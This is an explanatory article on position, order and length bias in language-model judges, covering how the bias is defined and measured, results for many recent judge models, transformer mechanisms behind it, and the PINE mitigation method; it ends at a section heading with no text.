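# Position, order and length bias in AI judges

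## What is an AI judge, and when does its verdict count as biased?

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use AI judges to grade answers that a simple program can't, to compare models for helpfulness or safety, and to provide the reward signal when training new models. Human graders can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive. These uses all depend on the judge basing its verdicts on what the answers contain. Since 2023, researchers have known that the length and order of the answers can also affect the verdicts.

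*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an open model trained from Meta's LLaMA, had each answered a question about business etiquette in Japan. Both answers had seven bullet points and covered mostly the same topics. GPT-4 was the judge, and the standard prompt in these tests told it not to let the order of the answers influence its decision. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 chose it as the more detailed answer. When the researchers swapped the two answers and changed nothing else, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's, again as the more detailed answer. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own, so the problem can be seen only by running both orders.

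People tolerate such lapses because most verdicts are sensible. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that the same team wrote, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of first-turn comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. These figures slightly overstate GPT-4's agreement with the experts because they cover only votes in which neither side called a tie, and they leave out every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict after a swap. When Zheng and colleagues included ties and counted the changed verdicts as ties, GPT-4's agreement with the experts was 66%, compared with 63% among the experts.

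### The forms of judging

In the etiquette case, GPT-4 did pairwise judging, which means it saw two candidates and had to name the better one or declare a tie. This method suits comparisons between models, because a developer can run two models on the same prompts and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model's outputs win. The work increases quickly as models are added, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

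In pointwise judging, the judge sees one candidate and gives it a score, often from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. In listwise judging, the judge sees three or more candidates in one prompt and ranks them or picks from them. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) connects picking with decision-making, where a system must choose among possible next steps, and with filtering, where it must choose which documents to keep.

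A judgment can use numerical scores and still be pairwise rather than pointwise. *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of pairwise prompt, which ask the judge to name the winner, place the pair on a single scale running from one answer to the other, or score each answer so that the higher score wins. In the third kind, the judge still sees both answers in some order. GPT-4's verdicts were less stable under a swap of the answers when Zheng's team asked it for two scores instead of a winner.

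A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how each rubric item in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, has a criterion and a positive or negative point value. The grading prompt, which *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reproduces in adapted form, gives the judge one conversation and one criterion. The judge must return a short explanation and a "true" or "false". If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them. Physicians have already decided what a good answer contains, so the judge only has to check the answer against their criteria. Developers can also use such checks in training, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses rubrics as a source of reward.

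More often the reward comes from a reward model, which developers train on preferences between answers. The usual kind is scalar, meaning it reads a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, with no explanation. During reinforcement learning, the model in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A fault in the scoring therefore affects what the new model learns, as well as how answers are ranked.

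Judges are also used in scalable oversight, the search for ways that weaker judges, human or AI, can supervise more capable systems. One such method is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the idea to Irving and colleagues in 2018 and compares it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), weak AI models judged debates between stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether such a judge's verdict can serve as a reward label for the stronger model. The prompt in a debate lists the two answers in some order. The debaters also speak in some order, which determines who has the first word and who has the last.

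### The Bradley–Terry model

Many rankings of AI models, and most reward models, rest on a small piece of mathematics that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s, for scoring tournaments.) Give candidate A a quality score a and candidate B a quality score b. The model then sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference a − b. It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

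In practice, people mostly use the model to estimate scores from the outcomes of many comparisons, by finding the scores that make those outcomes most probable. A leaderboard can use this method to turn pairwise verdicts into one ranking. Reward-model training similarly adjusts the network until the answers that people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

The formula does not include the order of the candidates. The simplest way to model a judge that favours the first position is to add a bonus, p, to the score of whichever candidate comes first. The difference inside the logistic function becomes a − b + p when A comes first and a − b − p when A comes second. If p is one point and A is better by half a point, A wins 82% of the time from first place and 38% of the time from second, so which candidate is more likely to win depends on the order. If A is better by four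 points, it wins 99% of the time from first place and 95% from second, and the bonus would be hard to notice.

Early data fit the idea that a judge gives a constant bonus to one position. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, Zheng and colleagues found that 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped. For GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were much more closely matched, the figure was 67.5%. However, a constant bonus is a simplification, since a judge may favor the first answer in one pair and the second in another.

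### What makes a verdict biased

A judge can be wrong without being biased. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the square root of 36, where one answer gives 6 and the other gives 7 with a confident explanation. A judge that prefers the second has misjudged its quality. They call this an error, and use "bias" for when the verdict changes systematically with something irrelevant to the task while the quality of every answer stays fixed. The irrelevant feature may be in an answer, such as its tone, or in the context, such as a note saying that most people liked the other answer. To keep error out of their measurements, they count only verdicts that were right at first and became wrong after they introduced the irrelevant feature.

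The same idea applies to a judge that reads one answer at a time. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) alter the surface of an answer without changing its facts or logic, then compare the scores of the two versions. An unbiased judge gives both versions the same score on average. Individual scores may still differ because language models can vary from run to run, but this random variation favours neither version.

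Random variation is easy to rule out as the cause when a verdict changes with the order of the answers. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) showed 100 pairs of answers to each of four small open models, with output randomness switched off. Repeating a pair in the same order changed no verdicts. Swapping the two answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

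*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) defines bias differently. It sorts comparisons into groups, such as all the pairs in which the first answer is longer, and counts a judge as biased if, within a group, its confidence in that answer differs systematically from the rate at which people prefer it. This definition is practical because nobody needs to produce two versions of an answer that differ in only one respect. But it makes human preference the standard of quality, so if people overrate long answers, a judge that overrates them to the same degree counts as unbiased. The choice of definition can therefore decide whether a judge counts as biased on length, though it makes little difference for position, since nobody defends a preference for whatever comes first.

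### Why position is easier to test than length

Swapping the order of two answers does not change their content, so position is never a valid reason to prefer one. If the winner changes after a swap, order influenced at least one of the two verdicts. This test requires no human label or correct answer, so it can detect bias even on questions where experts would disagree about which response is better.

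Length offers no such test, because an answer may be longer for a good reason, such as covering an exception that the shorter one missed or showing the working. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for their judges illustrates the difficulty. It tells the judge to consider the depth and "level of detail" of each response, and a few sentences later it tells the judge not to let length influence the evaluation. Because detail takes words, a judge that followed the first instruction perfectly would usually choose the longer answer, and anyone who only counted its choices would conclude that it had broken the second.

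Length bias has to mean a preference for longer (or shorter) text beyond what its content merits, and somebody has to decide what the content merits. The usual approach is to pad an answer without adding information. Xu's team had a language model insert a few explanatory or transitional phrases, then asked people to confirm that the quality had not changed. Zheng's team restated the items of a list. Whether padding leaves quality unchanged is still open to dispute, because it wastes the reader's time and a good judge might fairly take off a point for it.

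Zhou and colleagues' test set shows how much harder it is to test for length bias than for position bias. They began with 500 pairs of answers for each. To test for position bias, they only had to swap the answers, so they kept all 500 pairs. To test for length bias, they had one model rewrite both answers, making the better one less wordy and the worse one wordier. A second model then checked that the better answer was still better, and only 291 pairs passed. The rewriting may have damaged the other 209. But the checker was also an AI judge, and it may have rejected some sound pairs because of its own bias toward longer answers. The count alone doesn't show how many pairs failed for each reason.

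In the Bradley–Terry formula, a researcher can estimate the position bonus by assigning the order at random, which makes position independent of quality. The formula could also include a length bonus, as a term for the difference in length. But nobody can randomly assign an answer's length without changing the answer in other ways, so the estimate will mix the judge's bias with any real advantage the longer answers had.

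Scalar reward models can have length bias but not pairwise position bias. Such a model scores each answer separately, so swapping A and B changes neither score. However, it reads the whole answer, so its score can respond to length. In the results of Zhou and colleagues, the position column is blank for all seven scalar reward models. On the length test, the same models reversed between 12.5% and 38.2% of the verdicts they had initially got right.

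### The first demonstrations

In May 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that order alone could reverse a comparison between two models. They used ChatGPT to judge its own answers against those of Vicuna-13B, the weaker model. By changing only the order of the answers, they could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions.

In the same year, Zheng's team gave the biases the names that most later work uses. Position bias is a tendency to favor answers in certain positions. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are less clear or less accurate. Self-enhancement bias is a judge's preference for its own answers. The team suspected this bias but did not think its data could settle the matter. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favored some other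 models.

To test for position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice, then showed each pair of answers to a judge in both orders. The test was demanding because the two answers were almost equal in quality. GPT-4 gave consistent results on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2%, and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. When the judges were inconsistent, they mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Part of Claude-v1's inconsistency came from the labels. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining bias was towards the second answer. All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so they did not simply pick the first text they saw.

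These judges are long out of date. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 newer judges and reports less position bias in frontier and reasoning models than in small, cheap ones, though the bias has not disappeared.

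## How is position bias measured, and how large is it in current judges?

To measure position bias, researchers usually have the judge compare the same two candidates twice, swapping their order the second time. If the judge has to name a winner each time, it can pick the same candidate twice, whichever comes first both times, or whichever comes second both times. Researchers count these results in different ways, so the same judge can look badly biased by one count and almost unbiased by another.

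### Flip rate and first-pick rate

Suppose that two judges each see 100 pairs in both orders, with these results:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both orders | 60 | 60 |
| First candidate wins both times | 30 | 20 |
| Second candidate wins both times | 10 | 20 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| First-pick rate | 60% | 50% |

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes after the swap, which is 40% for both judges. The first-pick rate is the share of decisive verdicts, over both orders, that go to the candidate shown first. Judge 1 gives 200 verdicts. On its 60 consistent pairs, the winner is shown first once and second once, which makes 60 first picks. The 30 pairs on which it chose the first candidate twice add another 60, so its first-pick rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Judge 2's rate is 100 out of 200, or 50%, so it favors neither position overall, even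 though the order decided the winner on just as many pairs.

A developer who always lists the new model first would get an inflated win rate from Judge 1 but not, on average, from Judge 2. Using each verdict as a training label causes the same problem with both judges, because 40 of every 100 labels depend on the order.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. Without ties, it equals 100% minus the flip rate. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced a score called preference fairness to measure the direction of the changes as well. It runs from −1, when the judge always picks the candidate shown first, to 1, when it always picks the one shown second. A score of 0 means the judge favors neither position overall.

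Preference fairness is the difference between two counts as a share of all pairs. Let p be the number of pairs on which the candidate shown first won both times, and r the number on which the candidate shown second did. The raw score multiplies r by its share of the inconsistent pairs, then subtracts the same product for p. This gives (r² − p²)/(r + p), which simplifies to r − p. For Judge 1, the raw score is 10 × 0.25 − 30 × 0.75 = −20. Dividing by the 100 pairs gives −0.20, on a scale where −1 means the candidate shown first won both times on every pair.

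Other papers report net bias, the distance of the first-pick rate from 50%. For Judge 1 this is 0.10, half the size of its preference-fairness score, so figures from different papers may need converting before comparison. Without ties, net bias can't exceed half the flip rate, and it reaches that limit only when every flip favors the same position.

### Repeating the question without a swap

Test–retest reliability measures how well a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same pair again in the same order. Even a heavily biased judge can have almost perfect reliability. *Reliability without Validity* measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Qwen 3 8B, a small model that Alibaba released in April 2025, scored 0.992 on MT-Bench but changed 18.9% of its verdicts when the order of the pair was swapped. Google's Gemini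 2.5 Flash, from the same month, scored 0.988 and changed 12.2%.

The two results are compatible because the order of the candidates is part of the prompt. A judge that gives nearly the same output each time it reads the same prompt will also repeat any effect the order had on its verdict. A judge that always chose the first candidate would have perfect test–retest reliability, yet it would change its winner on every pair when the order was swapped. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4 Scout came close to always choosing the second candidate. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, it gave its usual verdict in 98% of repeated trials but named the same winner after a swap on only 12% of pairs. Nearly all its other verdicts favoured whichever solution came second.

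Repeating the same order is still useful because it shows how often verdicts would change without a swap. MiniMax M2.7 (March 2026) changed 18.1% of its MT-Bench verdicts after a swap, about as many as Qwen 3 8B. But when the order stayed the same, about 5.7% of MiniMax's verdicts still differed from the majority of three runs, which implies that any two runs would disagree on roughly 11% of pairs. The corresponding figure for Qwen 3 8B is about 1%. Order therefore explains nearly all of Qwen's flips, while much of MiniMax's flip rate may be ordinary variation between runs.

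### Separating the judge's bias from the quality of the pair

Order matters more when two answers are close in quality, so a judge's flip rate depends on the pairs tested as well as on the judge. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the preference itself, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model.

The judge described earlier gives a one-point bonus to the answer in first place, so answer A, which is better by half a point, wins 82% of the time from first place and 38% from second. In log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), these rates are +1.5 and −0.5. Half their sum is A's lead in quality, 0.5, and half their difference is the bonus, 1. A researcher who tested A only in first place would see +1.5 and couldn't tell whether A led by 0.5 and got the bonus or led by 1.5 without one.

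Judges usually return a label, not a probability, so the method has to collect evidence over many swapped pairs. Zhang and colleagues first tried it on 1,000 simulated comparisons with two artificial judges, one unbiased and one that favoured the first answer. It estimated their biases at 0.01 and 1.40 respectively. Their formula sets the bonus at twice the estimate, so the second judge would pick the first of two equal answers about 94% of the time, leaving ties aside. They then made pairs from SummEval, a collection of summaries that people had rated. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, judged each pair in both orders, and the method detected a systematic order effect.

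The method assumes that a judge's bonus is the same for every pair, but there is evidence that it varies. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested language models on choices between résumés and between colours. The models favoured the first option when all the options were good, and later ones when the options were worse. With three options, they also tended to favour the middle one. In a test set that mixed strong and weak candidates, the preferences for earlier and later options could cancel out, giving a net lean near zero even if order affected the model's choices throughout.

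### How ties change the figures

Many tests let the judge call a tie, and papers differ in how they count ties. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It names the same winner on 50, opposite winners on 10, a winner in one order and a tie in the other on 20, and a tie both times on 20. If the researcher counts only pairs with a winner in both orders, the flip rate is 10 out of 60, or 17%. If the researcher counts every changed verdict, it is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Both figures are correct, but a flip rate is not much use unless the reader knows how ties were counted.

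Forbidding ties doesn't remove the difficulty, because forced choices can't show how often a judge would have called a tie, as Zhang and colleagues prove. An even split between A and B could come from real but conflicting preferences, or from a judge that detects no difference and must pick one. In their simulation, forcing a choice made the error in the estimated tendency to tie about ten times as large.

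Ties can also distort net bias. An unbiased judge that calls a tie 10% of the time gives 45% of its verdicts to each candidate. If the total includes ties, its first-pick rate is 45%, and it appears to have a net bias of 0.05. This may have happened in part of *Reliability without Validity*. For nine of the 17 judges with both figures on MT-Bench, the net bias is more than half the flip rate, which would be impossible if every verdict named a winner. For Qwen 3 8B, it is larger than the whole flip rate. The two figures come from separate runs, which might explain some of the discrepancy but hardly all of it, so the flip rates are the safer guide.

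### Results on ordinary benchmark pairs

*Reliability without Validity* covers the widest range of recent judges, with 21 models tested on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons in March and April 2026. Net bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and half the judges scored 0.045 or below. In the smaller group tested for consistency, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, changed fewer than 4%.

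The median rose to 17% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs in areas such as mathematics and coding, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini rose from 12.7% to 38.0% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 3.8% to 2.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3.5% to 2.0%. These last two judges also agreed best with the correct labels. A likely reason is that a judge that can solve the problem sees a clear difference between the right and wrong answers, while one that can't may find both equally plausible and be influenced more by their order.

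The researchers turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning so that all the judges worked under similar conditions. They had predicted that three models designed to reason would have a net bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) had a net bias of 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) had 0.094. Because reasoning was suppressed, the results provide little evidence about whether it reduces the bias.

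The study by Shi and colleagues covers mostly older judges. Its main comparison has 15 models, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, and over 150,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with answers from Vicuna-13B. Position consistency ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like Judge 2, GPT-4 split its changed verdicts almost evenly between the two positions. Claude 3 Opus was consistent on 70% of pairs. Its preference-fairness score of 0.22 means that about 26 of every 30 changed verdicts favoured the second answer.

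A judge's position bias on one task didn't predict its bias on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench, scoring 0.01, but scored 0.22 on DevBench, a preference for the second solution. GPT-4 scored 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench, a preference for the first. The tie option may partly explain these differences, since only one of the benchmarks offered it, but the paper is inconsistent about which one.

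Shi and colleagues also had four judges pick the best of three answers. They rotated the answers so that each appeared once in every position, and counted a judge as consistent only if it chose the same answer in all three orders. Compared with judging pairs, consistency fell from 82% to 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 76% to 68% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 34% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of the fall comes from the stricter test, because a judge picking at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but only one in nine sets of three.

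Shi and colleagues attribute flips mainly to the quality gap between the answers. They measured the gap as the distance between a candidate's win rate and 50%, and found that judges were more consistent where it was larger. This definition produces some of the result by itself, because an inconsistent pair counts as half a win for each side. A judge that flipped on every pair would give every candidate a win rate of 50%, so the measured gap would be zero however different the answers were. The early GPT-4 tests by Zheng and colleagues, which compared closely matched and poorly matched models, are better evidence for the same conclusion.

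Easy pairs are common in these benchmarks. On more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, at least 12 of the 15 judges agreed on the verdict. Shi and colleagues found that position bias was more likely on the pairs that divided the judges. An average over the whole benchmark therefore understates the effect of order on close comparisons, which are the ones that matter when two models are similar in quality. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) raises a related problem with multiple-choice tests. If a model knows nearly all the answers, reordering the options can change few of its choices, even if it favors a position.

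### Results on near-tie pairs

Tests find much larger position bias when the two texts are close in quality. In April 2026, the independent benchmark author LechMazur (2026) released a test that has each judge compare two lightly edited versions of the same short story in both orders. The author had noticed that in everyday comparisons GPT-5.4 often preferred the first text, and built the benchmark "to shame the labs" into fixing this.

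*Ingest* (2026), a third-party review of the published data, describes the design. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each made the same limited change to a story, which produced 193 pairs of near-identical texts. The 27 judge models didn't see the editing instruction. They rated both versions from 1 to 7, then chose the first, the second, a tie or "insufficient". The flip rate covers only decisive pairs, those on which the judge named a winner in both orders.

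The median judge flipped on 44.8% of its decisive pairs. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning had the highest flip rate, at 66.3%. On average, the judges gave 63.3% of their picks to the first story, a net lean of about 0.13, and rated it 0.26 points higher. Mistral Large 3 favored the second story instead. On one story, about a midnight bakery, 87.5% of the decisive judges flipped.

Flip rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often each judge was decisive. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 19.8%, but it was decisive on only 54.9% of pairs and often called a tie. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had low flip rates while deciding many pairs, which is harder than achieving a low flip rate alone.

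All the pairs came from the same two editors, and nearly all were general short stories, so the 44.8% shouldn't be applied to other tasks. The benchmark also didn't test people on the same pairs. Citing earlier research on surveys, LechMazur thinks order affects people less than it affects these judges, but a reader choosing between two almost identical stories might also change their mind if the order were swapped.

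A second test with near-tie pairs uses advertisements. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 258 conversations, each with an answer and a matching advertisement. They placed the advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, kept the rest of the answer the same, and compared every pair of placements. Eight judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall. They could also call a tie.

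When the order of the two versions was swapped, the judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and the most stable judge did so 24.4% of the time. These rates include changes between a tie and a winner, so they are not directly comparable with the flip rates on the stories. The average was 33.9% when the advertisement had no label marking it as sponsored and 28.9% when it did. The label may have made the two versions easier to tell apart, which would fit the idea that order matters most when the judge has little else to base its verdict on.

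Two of the eight judges that Ai and colleagues tested, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are newer than any in the other two 2026 comparisons of many judges. Both have technical reports from the summer of 2026. The lowest error rate among the eight was 24.4%, so each of these two had an error rate at least that high.

### Results on identical answers

Soumik (2026) concludes in *Judging the Judges* that position bias is now negligible. This is a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues with the same short title. Soumik tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. Each saw 50 pairs of identical answers, so any choice of a winner could come only from position. The score was the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. No judge exceeded 0.04, a net difference of two verdicts out of 50.

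The result is sound, but it doesn't support such a general conclusion, because a judge can pass this test and still have a severe position bias. A model can recognise that two texts are identical and call a tie without weighing their quality. Claude-v1 could already do this in 2023, yet it changed most of its verdicts when the answers were merely similar.

Soumik's other results are consistent with this. Each judge saw 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders, and any disagreement between its two verdicts was recorded as a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with ties on 32.8% of the pairs. That figure is an upper limit on the share of verdicts that changed, because it includes some pairs that the judge called a tie both times. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria cut the ties to 12.5%, which the paper attributes to fewer disagreements between the two orders. Soumik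 calls the tendency to change verdicts with order "position sensitivity" and treats it as separate from position bias. In the worked example, position sensitivity corresponds to flips and position bias to net lean. The paper also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges ended up always choosing A on pairwise tasks.

### The same judge in different studies

Differences between the models explain only part of the disagreement between the studies, because the figures for a single judge vary almost as widely. The table's three middle columns come from *Reliability without Validity*, and "changed" is the share of verdicts that differed after a swap.

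| Judge and release date | Net bias, MT-Bench | Changed, MT-Bench | Changed, JudgeBench | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 66.3% of decisive story pairs (LechMazur); at least 24.4% on advertisements (Ai and colleagues) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | At least 24.4% on advertisements (Ai and colleagues) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | At least 24.4% on advertisements (Ai and colleagues) |
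| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0.008 | 7.4% | 14.6% | At most 32.8% on MT-Bench; net score at most 0.04 on identical answers (Soumik) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | Net score at most 0.04 on identical answers (Soumik) |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | About 20% on MT-Bench (Shi and colleagues); net score at most 0.04 on identical answers (Soumik) |

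The largest differences are probably due to how close the paired texts were. Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the steadiest judges on MT-Bench, yet it changed at least six times as many of its verdicts on the advertisements, where the paired texts differed only in the position of a couple of sentences. The counting rule can't explain this gap, because both studies counted changes to and from a tie.

GPT-5.4's verdict flipped when the order was swapped in 11.4% of pairs on MT-Bench and 66.3% on the stories. Neither rate is comparable to its net bias of 0.083, which measures how strongly it favors one position. Even the two flip rates are only roughly comparable, because the tests differed in several ways. The story pairs were much more closely matched, the 66.3% excludes every pair the model called a tie, and GPT-5.4 had written one of the two versions in each story pair. Its reasoning was off for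 MT-Bench and set to high for the stories, so reasoning did not make it immune to order.

Net figures understate how much order affects verdicts, even within one study. Claude Sonnet 4 had a net bias of only 0.008 on MT-Bench but changed 7.4% of its verdicts when the answer order changed, because the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

Prompts and settings matter too. Llama 3.3 70B changed about 20% of its verdicts in one study based on MT-Bench, by Shi and colleagues, and 7.7% in another, *Reliability without Validity*. Shi and colleagues compared every answer with one from Vicuna-13B. *Reliability without Validity* used the pairs that human experts had judged, a different prompt, and the minimum output randomness. The published results don't separate the effects of these differences.

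The ranking of judges can change with the task. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 looked similar on MT-Bench, where they changed 8.8% and 11.4% of their verdicts when the answers were swapped and had net biases of 0.094 and 0.083. On the story pairs, however, DeepSeek V3.2 was among the most stable judges and GPT-5.4 was the least stable of the 27. To know how much order will affect a judge, a developer therefore has to test it on swapped pairs from the intended task, including pairs of similar quality.

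## Why do language models favour a position, and does scoring one answer at a time avoid it?

The order of two answers can change a verdict only if the model processes earlier and later text differently. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, traced the difference to two components, causal attention and position embeddings. A transformer's other operations give the same result for a piece of text wherever it appears in the prompt. So these two components explain how order can matter, but not why one judge favours the first answer and another the second.

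### How order enters the computation

A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In every layer, attention updates each token's numbers by mixing in numbers from other tokens, with more weight on the tokens that seem relevant. Under causal attention, each update uses only the token itself and the tokens before it.

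In a pairwise prompt, the model processes the first answer without access to the second, but has full access to the first when it processes the second. It then bases its verdict on both readings, and swapping the answers changes each of them.

Causal attention also gives early text more influence with each layer. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, a third of the last token's content comes from the first token. The next layer increases that share because the second and third tokens now contain some of the first token's content too. The share rises to 61% after two layers and 79% after three. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that without position embeddings it approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text contains.

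Position embeddings have the opposite effect. The most popular kind, RoPE, makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, and attention tends to weaken as the distance grows. That favours text near the verdict, which is usually the second answer. Wu and colleagues calculated how the two effects combine in a simpler scheme, where the attention score drops by a fixed amount m for each token of distance. With t layers, the most influential text lies about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. If m is 0.1, that is 95 tokens back with 10 layers and 380 with 40. Adding layers moves this point towards the start of the prompt, and increasing m moves it towards the end.

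The same team trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favoured early items more, and position embeddings weakened the effect. When the match in the training lists was always first or last, networks with position embeddings did well at both ends and poorly in the middle. This U-shaped pattern, also seen in large language models, appeared in these experiments only after such training, which suggests that data matters as well as architecture.

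Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, derive a U-shaped position bias from the architecture alone. Their theory adds residual connections, which carry a token's existing content past each attention step and so stop the first token from dominating. They compared the theory's predictions with the measured influence of each token in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The error was about 85% smaller than for versions that left out residual connections or fixed their strength.

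Both theories concern how much a piece of text influences the output, not whether that influence is favourable. Neither predicts which answer will win, because extra attention to a flawed answer might help the judge detect its flaws.

### PINE: taking order out of the computation

Wang and colleagues went on to remove both sources of order from existing models, with no retraining. Their method, PINE (position-invariant inference), works in three steps:

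1. It lets the tokens of each answer draw on the other answer, whichever came first in the prompt. Within an answer, attention stays causal, because the model would otherwise lose track of the order of the words.
2. It measures how strongly each part of the prompt attends to each answer, leaving out the position embeddings. The score is adjusted for the answer's length. When the researchers tried a plain sum instead, position bias turned into length bias.
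3. It assigns new positions from these scores. Each answer counts as the last one when its own tokens are doing the reading, and the answers most relevant to it count as nearest. The verdict tokens likewise treat the answer they attend to most as the nearest.

None of these steps uses the original order, so the model must give the same output after a swap. The proof holds only if every layer has the change.

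The team tested nine open models from the Llama and Qwen families on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Compared with presenting the answers in random order, PINE raised overall accuracy by 0.6 to 5.1 points for eight models and lowered it by about one point for Qwen-1.5-72B. Gains were larger on reasoning pairs, where Llama-3-70B rose from 78.9% to 87.6% and overtook GPT-4o.

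Some of these gains are probably overstated. With random ordering, a judge's expected accuracy is the average of its accuracy when the right answer is always first and when it is always second. For Llama-3-70B on reasoning pairs, those figures were 87.8% and 80.3%, which average about 84%, but its reported random-order accuracy was 78.9%, lower than either. Measured against 84%, PINE gained about 3.5 points rather than 8.7, and the same correction leaves Llama-3-8B with almost no gain. Qwen-2.5-72B's improvement from 85.5% to 91.3% needs little correction, because its random-order score was close to the average of the other two.

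PINE roughly doubled the running time on judging tasks, and some models did worse on safety pairs and difficult chat pairs. Wang and colleagues found that judges sometimes answered the user's question instead of comparing the two replies. Another method, which blocks all attention between the answers and gives them the same positions, also removes the effect of order. But it scored only 56.5% on reasoning pairs with Llama-3-8B, compared with 73.4% for PINE. Comparing the answers evidently helps, so there is reason to be wary of judging them separately.

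PINE confirms that order enters through these two components. However, the proof would also hold for a network with random weights, so it can't explain why a particular judge prefers one position. Wang and colleagues came closer to an explanation with a question-answering task in which Llama-3 had to find the one document that contained the answer. They blocked attention between documents but kept RoPE, then compared the results with those from the unmodified model. The comparison suggested that causal attention favours distant text and RoPE favours nearby text, which they offer as a hypothesis. We don't yet know whether this also holds when a model compares answers instead of finding facts.

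### A preference for a place or for a label

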